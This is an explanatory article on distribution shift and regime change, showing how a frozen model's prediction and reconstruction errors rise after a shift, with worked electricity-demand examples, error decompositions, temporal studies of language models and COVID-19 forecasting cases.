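# Rising model error as a signal of distribution shift and regime change

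## Distribution shift, regime change and two kinds of model error

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of the data a statistical model learned from and that of the data it receives in use. Nearly all such models assume that new data will resemble old data. When that assumption fails, the model's errors usually grow, and its operators can treat the growth as a useful but fallible warning that something in the world has changed. A well-known example is the spring of 2020, when COVID-19 lockdowns upset forecasts built on years of ordinary behaviour.

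A city utility, for example, might forecast the next day's electricity demand. For each past day, it has a record of the inputs, X, and the outcome, Y. The inputs are the temperature, the day of the week, the time of year, and the demand one day and one week earlier. The outcome is the electricity the city used that day. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its forecasts from past inputs are close to past outcomes. Deployment means running the trained model on new days, when X is available but Y is not. A model is frozen if its parameters are not changed after training.

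Real utilities use models very similar to this one. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) describes a forecaster for all of France, trained on data from January 2012 to August 2019. It has a separate equation for each half-hour of the day, but its inputs are close to those of the city's model: type of day, time of year, several smoothed versions of the temperature, and the load one day and one week earlier.

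### Covariate, concept and label shift

The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome. It splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X)

P(X) describes how often each kind of day occurs. P(Y | X) is the distribution of demand on a given kind of day, and the forecaster is meant to estimate the middle of that distribution. Either factor can change.

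In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. Suppose the city has a summer hotter than any in its records. People respond to a 39-degree day as they always would have, by running their air conditioners, but the model had almost no such days to learn from. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on pictures from sunny days. Snow may well change the detector's output even though it doesn't change what counts as a car.

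In concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes. A cold Tuesday in March 2020 had the same temperature and place in the calendar as many earlier Tuesdays, but much lower electricity demand because offices were shut. Obst and colleagues found that the daily demand curve in both France and Italy moved towards the shape of a Saturday. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, rank concept shift as the hardest of the common types of shift to deal with. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) explains that this is because P(Y | X) is what a predictive model tries to estimate.

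Label shift uses the other way of splitting the joint distribution, P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X | Y). The frequency of outcomes, P(Y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(X | Y), stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues restrict the term to problems where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Demand forecasting doesn't fit because weather, the input, affects demand, the outcome. Suppose the utility has a second model that detects broken meters from their readings. 1% of meters are broken, and 90% of those read zero overnight, as do 2% of working meters because some flats are empty. A meter that reads zero then has a 31% chance of being broken. If an ageing batch starts to fail and the share of broken meters rises to 5%, broken and working meters each produce the same readings as before, but the chance that a meter reading zero is broken rises to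 70%, while a frozen model still estimates 31%.

That arithmetic also shows that the three types overlap. The label shift changed P(Y | X), and it also changed P(X), since zero readings rose from 2.9% of all meters to 6.4%. In *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) make the general point from Bayes' rule that if one of the four distributions changes, at least one other must change with it. The three types differ in which distributions stay fixed.

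Researchers disagree about how often only one factor changes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift strictly, with P(X) unchanged, and regard simultaneous changes in both factors as rarer and, when they wrote, impossible to solve. Bayram and colleagues think simultaneous changes are common in practice, and the electricity example supports their view. Lockdown changed Tuesday's demand, which is one of Wednesday's inputs, so within a day a concept shift had become a shift in the inputs too. A looser definition, which counts any change in the relation between inputs and outcome as concept shift, is more practical.

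The type of shift also depends on which variables were recorded. If the city's model had taken the number of people travelling to work as an input, much of the lockdown would have appeared as covariate shift, with a known variable taking an extreme value. Without that input, the same event appears as a change in how demand responds to a cold Tuesday. Barboza and colleagues give a medical example. Sicker patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover, so if the mix of severity changes and nobody recorded severity, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes even though the drug works as before. Data on treatment and recovery alone are not enough to distinguish this from a drug that has stopped working.

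### Breaks, slow changes and regimes

Shifts also differ in how they unfold. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes each one by a start point, an end point and the width between them, which is zero for an abrupt change. Real changes are rarely that abrupt. The French lockdown began at midday on 17 March 2020, but Obst and colleagues count from the 16th because people had already changed their habits.

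In the technical sense of a gradual change, old and new patterns coexist for a while. If employers in the city adopt working from home on Fridays one after another, some Fridays look like the old kind and some like the new, and the new kind becomes more common until it replaces the old. An incremental change happens in small steps, without this mixture. Electric cars, for example, add a little to the night-time load every month, so no single date divides before from after. A temporary change ends and the old pattern returns, as when a lockdown lifts. In a recurring change, a pattern that had gone away comes back, as when a second lockdown follows the first.

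None of these is the same as an outlier. A storm that cuts off half the city for an afternoon produces one terrible forecast, and the model is fine the next day. Bayram and colleagues report a proposal to include this distinction in the definition by requiring a new pattern to last at least two time points. That is a short minimum, since two days of storm damage would meet it, and anyone running a monitor has to decide how long a pattern must last to count.

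Seasonal change is harder to classify. Bayram and colleagues list seasonality among the causes of drift, while *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) treats hotter summers and cooler winters as part of the pattern rather than as drift. Both can be right, depending on the training data. July data is a distribution shift for a model trained only on data from January to May, but not for one that has seven years of records and the time of year among its inputs.

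Economists use "regime change" to mean a shift, often abrupt, from one lasting pattern of behaviour in a time series to another. The standard example is a recession. In the simplest model in Hamilton's *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (2016), growth in each quarter equals an average that depends on the current regime, plus random noise. The average is positive in an expansion and negative in a recession, and the economy moves between the two with fixed probabilities. Using the official US recession dates, growth averages an annual rate of 4.5% in expansions, and an expansion has a 95% chance of continuing into the next quarter, which implies that expansions typically last about five years. Economists can't observe the regime directly, so they have to infer it from the growth figures, and Hamilton takes seriously the rival view that a recession is only a string of unusually bad luck.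 A week of large forecast errors could likewise reflect either a regime change or bad luck.

Hamilton also covers structural breaks, where the change happens at a particular date and the model does not provide for a return to the earlier regime. In forecasting, a model that includes both expansions and recessions handles a recession much as the city's model handles July. If the model was fitted only to an expansion, the recession is a distribution shift. The same is true of any regime change when a model has learned only the earlier regime. But many distribution shifts, such as the slow spread of electric cars, are too gradual to count as regime changes.

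Machine learning's nearest term is "concept drift", but papers define it differently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues treated it as another name for concept shift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, used it more broadly for any change over time in the joint distribution, partly because so many other papers already did. Barboza and colleagues still use the broad sense in 2026, with "real" drift for changes in P(Y | X) and "virtual" drift for changes in P(X) alone, but they use "distributional shift" for real drift only. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also found a published definition of covariate shift in which P(Y | X) changes, the reverse of the usual meaning. Because usage varies this much, it is safer to check the formula in each paper.

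### Prediction error

Prediction error is the gap between a model's prediction and the outcome that later turns up. There are several ways to score it. Write y for the city's actual demand on a day and ŷ for the forecast. The squared error is (y − ŷ)², and it weighs large misses heavily: one miss of 1,000 megawatt-hours counts for twice as much as two misses of 500 put together. People often report the square root of its average, the root mean squared error, because that is back in the units of demand. The mean absolute percentage error divides each miss by the actual demand before averaging over n days:

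MAPE = (100 / n) × Σ |(y − ŷ) / y|

A forecast of 21,000 on a day when the city uses 20,000 is 5% out.

Whether a model's error rises can depend on how it is measured. Obst and colleagues tested several models, including ARIMA, a time-series model that extrapolates from past load. Between the months before the lockdown and the first month of lockdown, ARIMA's percentage error rose from 4.10% to 5.44%, but its root mean squared error fell slightly, from 3,341 to 3,248 megawatts. Demand had fallen, so errors of about the same size were a larger percentage of it.

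Models that output probabilities are usually scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Suppose the utility's model gives a 90% chance that demand will pass the level at which reserve plants must start. The log loss is about 0.1 if demand passes that level and 2.3 if it doesn't. Economists use the same quantity with the sign reversed. To fit a regime model, Hamilton maximises the log likelihood, which is the sum, over all quarters, of the log of the probability density the model gave to the observed growth figure.

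All of these scores require y. The city has it by the next morning, but a bank that predicts whether borrowers will repay may wait years. Bayram and colleagues name this need for quick feedback as the main difficulty with monitoring a model through its performance.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder can provide a score without waiting for outcomes. It is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The encoder turns an input x, a list of d numbers, into a code h of p numbers, with p smaller than d. The decoder turns h back into a list of d numbers, x′. Training adjusts both parts to reduce a loss, usually the mean squared difference between x and x′. For the city, x might hold 48 numbers, yesterday's 24 hourly demand readings and 24 hourly temperatures, and h might hold four. Four can be enough because the readings are related. A cold morning goes with a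 high breakfast peak, which on a working day goes with a certain kind of afternoon. A network that could copy any input perfectly would be useless here. The chapter *Autoencoders* in Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning* explains that designers therefore restrict the network so that it copies only approximately, and only inputs that resemble the training data.

The gap between x and x′ is the reconstruction error. It is small on a day whose readings fit the old patterns. If a Tuesday has the demand curve of a Saturday, the code cannot express the combination well, and the error should rise. *Detecting the Unexpected* (2026) applies this idea to bridges by training an autoencoder on sensor readings from normal operation and flagging any reading whose reconstruction error passes a threshold.

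The utility can compute this score as soon as the inputs arrive, before it knows tomorrow's demand. But the score contains no information about Y beyond what is already in X. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that without outcomes, a monitor can detect only changes that show up in the inputs. Such a monitor can't detect a pure concept shift, which leaves P(X) unchanged. The score also misses some unusual inputs, because an autoencoder can reconstruct certain anomalies quite well, as *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows.

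### A frozen model and a reference period

The basic method is the same for both errors. An analyst freezes the model and records its error over a reference period of normal data, which shows how large the error usually is and how much it varies from day to day. The analyst then keeps recording and looks for departures from that baseline. The model is frozen because, if its parameters were updated as new data arrived, a small error could mean either that nothing had changed or that the model had adapted to the change.

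The figures from France show the method at its most favourable. Obst and colleagues ran their model without updating it from September 2019 to mid-March 2020, and its mean absolute percentage error was 1.39%. The error rose to 4.83% in the first month of lockdown, about three and a half times as much, then fell to 3.12% over the following seven and a half weeks, which included the end of the lockdown. The rise was obvious without a statistical test, but most shifts are harder to detect than a national lockdown. Splitting the error into its parts helps explain why a shift has this effect on a model that isn't updated.

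The reference period should come after the training data, as it does here. Training lowers the error on the training data, so a monitor that used those errors as its baseline would flag every later month. The reference period should also cover the ordinary range of conditions. The French one covers autumn and winter but not summer, so if the error had risen in July 2020, data from those months could not have shown whether the cause was the pandemic or the heat.

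## Why a frozen model's error rises after a shift

A demand forecast can miss for two reasons. Demand varies between days with identical inputs, so even the best possible forecast has some error. The forecast may also be above or below the average demand for days with those inputs. A distribution shift can make either problem worse. Retraining can correct the second problem but can't make demand less variable, so it helps to know how much of a rise in error comes from each.

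### Noise and mismatch

Call the distribution of the data in the reference period P and the distribution after the shift Q. The frozen model is a fixed function f that turns inputs x into a forecast f(x). Let m_Q(x) be the true average demand, under Q, on days with inputs x. The utility doesn't know m_Q, but any day's miss splits around it:

Y − f(X) = (Y − m_Q(X)) + (m_Q(X) − f(X))

Squaring the right-hand side gives the two squares plus twice the product of the brackets. Now take all the days that share the same inputs and average over them. The bracket m_Q(X) − f(X) is the same number on all of those days, because f is frozen and m_Q depends only on the inputs. The bracket Y − m_Q(X) averages to zero, because m_Q is the average of Y. The product therefore averages to zero and drops out. Averaging over the inputs as well gives

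E_Q[(Y − f(X))²] = E_Q[Var_Q(Y | X)] + E_Q[(m_Q(X) − f(X))²]

Here E_Q is an average over the new distribution, and Var_Q(Y | X) is the variance of demand among days with the same inputs.

The variance term is the irreducible noise. It doesn't involve f, and no model with the same inputs can have an error below it. The other term is the mismatch, the average squared distance between the forecast and the true mean.

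When training has gone well, f is close to the true mean under P and the mismatch is near zero. The mismatch can't be negative, so almost any change in the relation between inputs and outcome makes it larger, which is why error usually rises after a shift. A change in the inputs alone can also raise the mismatch if it brings more of the days on which f was already a poor estimate. Noise can go up or down after a shift.

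### The same error from two causes

Let x measure how cold a day is, and suppose demand averages 10x, with noise of standard deviation 1. The city's model, f(x) = 10x, predicts average demand exactly, so its mean squared error of 1 comes entirely from noise.

Then offices close, and demand drops by 4 at every x. The true mean is now 10x − 4, but the frozen model still predicts 10x, so the squared mismatch is 16 every day. The noise variance is still 1, which brings the mean squared error to 17. In another city with the same model, mean demand is still 10x, but demand becomes erratic and the noise variance rises from 1 to 17. The mean squared error is again 17, even though there is no mismatch, so it does not distinguish the two cities.

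The two cities differ in their mean residual, the average of actual demand minus forecast, which is −4 in the city with closed offices and 0 in the erratic one. One day of data isn't enough to see this, because residuals in the erratic city have a standard deviation of about 4.1, so a residual of −4 is ordinary there. Over 17 independent days, the standard error of the mean falls to 1, and an average of −4 would be four standard errors from zero. Subtracting 4 from every forecast brings the error in the city with closed offices back to 1. In the erratic city, no change to f will help, so the utility has to hold more power in reserve or find a new input that explains the swings.

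The mean residual can miss a mismatch when errors in opposite directions cancel. If a large factory moves all its production to alternate days, demand might be 4 higher than before on the days it runs and 4 lower on the others. The mean residual is then 0, but the mean squared error is 17. How much of that error is irreducible depends on which inputs the utility records. For a model whose only input is x, all 17 is noise, because that is the variance at a given x. Once the utility adds the factory's schedule to the inputs, the variance on days with the same inputs is 1 again, and the other 16 becomes mismatch that retraining can remove.

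### The same split for log loss

Log loss divides in a similar way. Write q(y | x) for the true probability of an outcome after the shift and p(y | x) for the probability from the frozen model. Since −log p equals −log q plus log(q/p), averaging over Q gives

E_Q[−log p(Y | X)] = H_Q(Y | X) + E_Q[KL(q(· | X) ‖ p(· | X))]

H_Q(Y | X) is the conditional entropy, the log loss of a forecaster who uses the true probabilities, and it corresponds to noise. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) when outcomes follow q. It corresponds to mismatch because it is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise.

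If the utility forecasts a 90% chance that demand will pass the level at which reserve plants start, and this happens on 90% of such days, the expected log loss is 0.33, all of it entropy. If a shift lowers the true rate to 50% while the forecast stays at 90%, the expected loss rises to 1.20. Of the 0.88 increase, 0.37 comes from the outcome becoming harder to predict, because a yes-or-no event is least predictable at 50%. The other 0.51 is divergence, which a model with the right probabilities would avoid.

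### New inputs or a new relation

Noise and mismatch describe the error after a shift. To find what drove the change from P to Q, an analyst can compare the model's loss on similar days before and after. Let R_P(x) be the average loss on days with inputs x in the reference period, and R_Q(x) the average loss on such days afterwards. Then the total change in loss is

E_Q[R_Q(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)] = (E_Q[R_P(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)]) + E_Q[R_Q(X) − R_P(X)]

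The part in round brackets changes the mix of days but keeps the old loss for each kind of day. The last part keeps the new mix and changes the loss. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from this split to search for subgroups with a large drop in performance, which an average can hide. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) relates such splits to the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition of 1973, which divides a disparity into similar parts.

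Suppose the model's average squared error is 1 on mild days and 9 on hot days, and 10% of reference days are hot. Its overall error is 1.8. In the new period, 40% of days are hot, and the error on hot days has risen to 12 because more people have bought air conditioners. The overall error is now 5.4. If the error on hot days had stayed at 9, the new mix of days would have given an overall error of 4.2. The change in inputs therefore accounts for 2.4 of the increase, and the change in the relation between inputs and outcome accounts for the other 1.2.

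Those shares depend on the order of the calculation, and the data give no reason to prefer either order. If the analyst changes the relation first, while only 10% of days are hot, that change accounts for just 0.3, and the change in inputs accounts for 3.3.

The problem is worse when the reference period had no hot days, because nobody can then estimate R_P for a hot day or compute the split. A large miss on the first 39-degree day could mean that the model extrapolated badly from an unchanged relation, or that people now behave differently in the heat. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) deals with this by comparing the two relations only on inputs that are common in both periods. It defines a shared distribution S, whose density at x is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the input densities before and after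 the shift. This is small wherever either density is small. The change in loss then has three parts: the move from the old inputs to the shared ones under the old relation, the change of relation on the shared inputs, and the move from the shared inputs to the new ones under the new relation. With the numbers above, 18% of the days in S are hot, and the three parts are 0.65, 0.55 and 2.40.

Cai and colleagues' motivating case is a model that predicts whether people have jobs, trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland, where its accuracy falls from 70% to 61%. If Maryland has more of the people who were already hard to classify in West Virginia, refitting the model with more weight on those people may be enough. If the errors come from groups that were rare in West Virginia, someone has to survey those groups in Maryland. If similar people have different chances of having a job in the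 two states, the model needs new outcome data or new inputs. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the first two cases, which both involve a change in inputs, can be somewhat arbitrary.

The split into noise and mismatch is still needed alongside this method. In both cities with an error of 17, the inputs stayed the same, so the whole increase counts as a change of relation. Only the residuals show that one model needs correcting and the other doesn't.

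### Why some models suffer more

Two models can have very different errors after the same shift, because the mismatch depends on f. One cause of this difference is a stand-in feature, an input that is useful only because it tracks a variable missing from the model's inputs. For example, the day of the week stands in for the number of people at work, so when offices close, the model still adds the usual Tuesday amount to its prediction.

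The more a model depends on a stand-in, the more its error rises when the stand-in fails. If a linear model gives a stand-in the weight w, and the stand-in drifts by d from what it used to track, the forecast is off by wd. If the model was accurate before, its mean squared error rises by w²d². Splitting the weight equally between two stand-ins cuts that increase to a quarter if only one of them fails, but it doesn't help if both fail together, as the day of the week and the school timetable would in a lockdown.

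Finding the feature responsible is harder in a real model. *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (Garg, Shukla and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicted whether airline customers would buy extras. Its score fell from 75% in training to 50%, which is no better than chance on the measure used, while customers changed how far ahead they booked. But all five booking features examined had shifted, and so had the probability of a purchase, so we can't attribute the fall to how far ahead customers booked alone.

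Extrapolation can cause large errors even when the relation is unchanged. Suppose demand follows 10x until x reaches 5, when every heater in the city is on, and stays at 50 on colder days. A model trained on mild winters learns f(x) = 10x, which fits its training data exactly. On a day with x = 8 it forecasts 80, and the squared mismatch is 900. A decision tree, whose forecast is constant beyond the edge of its training data, would have forecast about 50. The tree would have been right by luck, because the mild winters fit both models equally well, and the straight line would have been right if the city had more heaters to switch on.

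### When the error stays flat or falls

Error can also fall after a real shift, most simply because the cases become easier. If hot days disappear from the example above, the model's error drops from 1.8 to 1, although the distribution of the inputs has changed. A shift can also cancel an error the model already had. If its forecasts were always 2 too low and demand falls by 2, the forecasts become correct.

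A shift can also increase the mismatch and reduce the noise, leaving the error unchanged. Suppose a factory closes in the city where f(x) = 10x. Average demand falls by 0.6, and because the factory's output was erratic, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 1 to 0.8. The mismatch is now 0.36 and the noise variance 0.64, so the mean squared error is still 1. With enough days of data, the mean residual of −0.6 would reveal the change.

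With log loss, the effect can be stronger. If the true chance of needing the reserve plants rises from 90% to 99% while the frozen model still forecasts 90%, the expected loss falls from 0.33 to 0.13. Yet the divergence has risen from zero to 0.07, and a retrained model could reach a loss of 0.06. To detect this mismatch, an analyst needs to know how well an up-to-date model would do on the same data.

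### Language models and newer text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and its developers train it to reduce log loss. The expected log loss is the sum of entropy, which is how unpredictable the text would be even to a perfect model, and divergence, which measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true ones. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) cites 2021 work by Lazaridou and colleagues, who found that language models perform worse on text from after their training period and that making them larger does not by itself solve the problem.

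A model can score worse on newer material without being out of date, because the material may be harder for any model. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine models on puzzles written by people. All nine scored 6 to 24 percentage points lower on puzzles posted after the cutoff, the date when training data ends, than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. The older puzzles may have been in the training data, or the newer ones may be harder in ways that affect weaker models more. With only 56 puzzles from after the cutoff, just three of the drops exceeded twice their standard error, and the study couldn't separate the two explanations.

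Scores can change with the date of the material even when no cutoff is involved. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, and both did better on the later articles. On a test of matching citations to scientific papers, they did worse on later papers.

To control for how hard each year's text is to predict, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on web text from each year. Let L(s, t) be the loss of a model trained on text from year s and tested on text from year t. They report the excess loss L(s, t) − L(t, t). Both losses include the entropy of year t's text, so it cancels, leaving the difference between the two models' divergences from the distribution of that text. In all three collections of web text, the excess loss grew steadily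 with the gap in years. It was larger for older models tested on newer text than for newer models tested on older text.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained a series of larger models, with 3 billion parameters, each on web text up to a different date between 2013 and 2024. They compared each model's loss with that of the model trained up to July 2024. On web pages from after their own training data, the earlier models' log loss was on average 0.163 higher per token, which means they typically gave the actual next token about 15% less probability. The gap was 0.107 on news sites and 0.066 on Wikipedia. Part of the gap is unrelated to age, since the earlier models also trained on less text, but on web pages from around the end of their training data the gap was only 0.037.

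Their results also suggest that new facts explain only part of the rise. They measured loss on proper nouns in Wikipedia, and the gap was 0.080 for passages that had changed and 0.061 for passages that had not. The gap varied much more by subject. It was 0.196 on the documentation of PyTorch, a fast-changing programming library, and 0.015 on that of the older library NumPy. On answers to mathematics questions it was −0.022, so the earlier models did slightly better than the newest one.

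The effect of new facts is clearer when two models with different cutoffs answer the same questions, because the difficulty is then identical. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using forecasting questions about events in the last quarter of 2024. They used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204, while DeepSeek-V3.2, whose data ran to around the end of the year, scored 0.136. On questions about events after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek-V3.2's 0.23. Since general ability doesn't explain DeepSeek-V3.2's advantage on the 2024 questions, its training data probably contained many of the answers.

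Models trained only on old text allow a comparison over much longer periods. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model on English text from before 1931 and measured its log loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Some later text had got into the training data, which would tend to make the rise smaller. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar test on 2,344 events, with a modern model for comparison. The modern model's loss stayed flat or fell slightly for recent events, so the later descriptions were no harder for it. However, another modern model had helped choose the events, which favoured events familiar to modern models.

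*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) controlled for more of these problems. Its main model was trained only on Chinese books selected as written before 1840, and Liu tested it on a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927. To adjust for some passages being harder for every model, Liu divided this old model's loss by a modern model's loss. The ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, with a 95% interval of 1.33 to 1.44. When Liu replaced the old model with each of four other modern models, the figure was between 0.99 and 1.01.

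Liu then trained two smaller models, one on the same books as the main model and the other on those books plus court records and books from after 1820, which added 2.7% to its text. The extra material cut the rise from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models' losses were almost identical for every decade up to the 1810s and separated in the 1820s, where the added records begin. Missing information about the period therefore caused about half of the rise, and Liu could not explain the rest. Unfamiliar prose may also raise a model's loss. Liu trained a third small model without any books from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644. Its loss on events after 1840 was 17% higher than that of the model trained on books up to 1840, though neither had learned from records of those years. Liu attributes this gap to familiarity with the official prose of the Qing, which helps a model whatever events the text describes.

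## What happened to deployed models during the COVID-19 pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic was a natural experiment for prediction models. In the spring of 2020, people changed how they worked, travelled and used hospitals within days, on well-known dates. The resulting distribution shifts affected models with little else in common at about the same time. Researchers already knew that a shift had happened, so they could look directly at its effect on the errors.

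The pandemic's effect on deployed models is hard to measure. Comparing errors from before and after March 2020 also means comparing winter with spring. Many results come from replays, in which researchers run a model over stored data as if it were live, and some researchers retrained their models along the way. Papers about models that failed are probably also easier to publish than papers about models that kept working, so the published cases may exaggerate how often models failed.

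### Electricity demand

The French forecaster is a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate smooth effect for each input. Électricité de France, the country's main electricity provider, uses this kind of model as its lead forecasting tool. The error is usually about 1%, but in the first weeks of lockdown it was around 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. Obst and colleagues, who work at the company, trained their version on data from January 2012 to August 2019. They then measured its error, and that of several alternatives, over three later periods. Each cell below gives the mean absolute percentage error and the root mean squared error in megawatts.

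| Method | 1 Sept 2019 – 15 Mar 2020 | 16 Mar – 15 Apr 2020 | 16 Apr – 7 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model, frozen | 1.39%, 1,085 | 4.83%, 2,961 | 3.12%, 1,753 |
| Additive model plus ARIMA correction | 1.34%, 1,050 | 4.28%, 2,654 | 2.65%, 1,464 |
| ARIMA alone | 4.10%, 3,341 | 5.44%, 3,248 | 5.59%, 3,135 |
| Static Kalman filter | 1.38%, 1,077 | 4.81%, 2,923 | 2.85%, 1,588 |
| Static Kalman filter with break | – | 2.79%, 1,954 | 1.59%, 855 |
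| Dynamic Kalman filter | 1.26%, 979 | 3.66%, 2,351 | 1.89%, 1,002 |
| Dynamic Kalman filter with break | – | 2.73%, 1,902 | 1.62%, 854 |
| Fine-tuned on French lockdown data | – | 2.78%, 1,917 | 1.80%, 938 |
| Corrected using Italian data | – | 4.11%, 2,364 | 6.09%, 2,713 |
| Every day forecast as a Saturday | 8.33%, 6,425 | 6.09%, 3,970 | 8.40%, 4,616 |
| Weighted combination of all forecasts | 1.28%, 1,005 | 2.54%, 1,636 | 1.49%, 766 |

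The frozen model's error rose to 3.5 times its earlier level in percentage terms but only 2.7 times in megawatts, because demand had fallen. Obst and colleagues gave the models recorded temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so a utility forecasting in real time would probably have had larger errors in all three periods.

The frozen model kept forecasting too much demand, even though its inputs included the previous day's demand, which already reflected the drop. In the version fine-tuned on lockdown data, the parameters that changed most were the ones linking each day's demand to the day before, which suggests an explanation. Before the pandemic, demand rose sharply from Sunday to Monday, and the frozen model still added the usual rise. Under lockdown every day looked much like a Saturday, so fine-tuning lowered the Monday parameter and raised the Saturday one.

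The adaptive versions recovered much of the lost accuracy. A Kalman filter rescales the model's effects as new demand figures arrive. The dynamic filter with a break removed about 60% of the rise in percentage error in the first month and nearly 90% in the following weeks. A little under half of the first month's improvement came from the break, a setting that allows one large jump on 16 March. The static filter depended much more on the break, and without it was barely better than the frozen model. Obst and colleagues could supply the date because the lockdown was public knowledge. For a less visible shift, an operator would need an alarm to supply it.

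Two simple fixes did badly by themselves. The first forecast every day as a Saturday, because the daily demand curve had come to look like a Saturday's. It forecast too little demand, and its error in the first month was 6.09%. Adding it to the weighted combination still cut the error from 3.01% to 2.54%, because its underestimates offset the other methods' overestimates. The second applied a correction from Italy, which locked down a week before France. It worked well at the start, with a root mean squared error of 1,984 megawatts over 16 and 17 March, against 3,005 for the frozen model. Then Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the corrected model had almost twice the error of the frozen one.

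Neural networks that forecast electricity load in New York State also became less accurate. Wang and Wang (2021), in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, trained three networks on load and weather data from January 2017 up to the stay-at-home order of 22 March 2020, then used them to forecast load one day ahead for the next ten weeks. The mean absolute percentage error rose from 2.97% to 4.48% for a plain network, and from 3.22% to 5.32% and 2.78% to 4.85% for two types designed for sequences. Wang and Wang don't say which weeks the pre-order errors cover, so part of the increase may be seasonal. The worst days, with errors above 10%, came some 40 to 60 days after the order.

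Training the New York networks only on weekends from before the order reduced their errors to between 3.85% and 4.13%. Adding daily COVID-19 case and death counts didn't help. With those inputs the three errors were 7.15%, 5.38% and 8.05%, compared with 4.04% to 4.26% for networks that used weather. Case counts are indirectly connected to electricity use, and the networks had only a few weeks of non-zero values to learn from.

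How much the error rises also depends on the model. *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (Pelekis, Schoinas and colleagues, 2023) compared three neural architectures on Portuguese electricity demand. When the models were trained on 2009 to 2017 and tested on 2019, the best version of each had an error of 2.00% (N-BEATS, a deep stack of simple layers), 2.09% (LSTM, which reads a series step by step) and 2.24% (TCN, which applies filters across a window of past values). When they were retrained with one more year of data and tested on 2020, errors rose in spring and summer, especially for N-BEATS and LSTM, while TCN lost much less accuracy.

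TCN, the least accurate architecture in 2019, was the most robust in 2020. Pelekis and colleagues suggest that it had fitted the old patterns less closely, so its error rose less when they changed. One country and one event can't establish a general rule, but the result is a reason for caution when comparing alarms across models. The same lockdown caused a large rise in error for one model and a small rise for another, so the size of the rise doesn't measure how much the world has changed.

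### Economic forecasts

In April 2016 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York began publishing a weekly "nowcast", an estimate of GDP growth in the current quarter. *Nowcast bleg* (2020), a blog post, describes an email from the bank dated 31 July 2020 that gave the nowcast for second-quarter growth as −13.75% at an annual rate. The official estimate, published the day before, was −32.9%. Swings in economic data during the pandemic made the bank's model hard to estimate, and it suspended publication in September 2021.

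The New York Fed relaunched its nowcast in 2023 with a new model. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) reports what that model would have forecast in earlier years, with its parameters re-estimated every quarter and only the data available at each date. The mean squared error of the final nowcast was 1.3 from the second quarter of 2006 to the end of 2019, and 7.7 from the end of 2020 to early 2023. A typical miss therefore grew from about 1.1 percentage points of growth to 2.8. Both figures exclude the two most extreme quarters of 2020.

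This model was not frozen, and it includes a COVID-19 component, specified with hindsight, that is active only from March to September 2020. Its mean squared error still rose about sixfold. Its reconstructed estimate for the second quarter of 2020 fell to −143.1% in early May, after the April employment figures came out, and ended at about −36.6%.

The later period has only ten quarters, though, and one of them accounts for 39% of the total squared error. The published nowcast for the first quarter of 2022 was 4.1%, and the first official figure was −1.4%. Without that quarter, the mean squared error would still be 5.3. The misses went in both directions, and official growth averaged only 0.3 points above the nowcast, so there is little sign of a steady bias that a fixed correction could remove. In that respect, the US economy looked more like the city whose demand became erratic than the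 one whose offices closed.

A decision tree forecasts the average outcome of a group of past cases, so it can't forecast a value below the lowest in its training data. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović, 2021) tested a range of methods on 112 monthly UK indicators. This limit hurt forecasts of hours worked, which fell far below their usual range. Some versions of a hybrid method, which fits a small linear model within each group, could forecast the unprecedented fall. They also avoided a mistake that models that extrapolate freely may make, which is to forecast collapses in employment and house prices that didn't happen.

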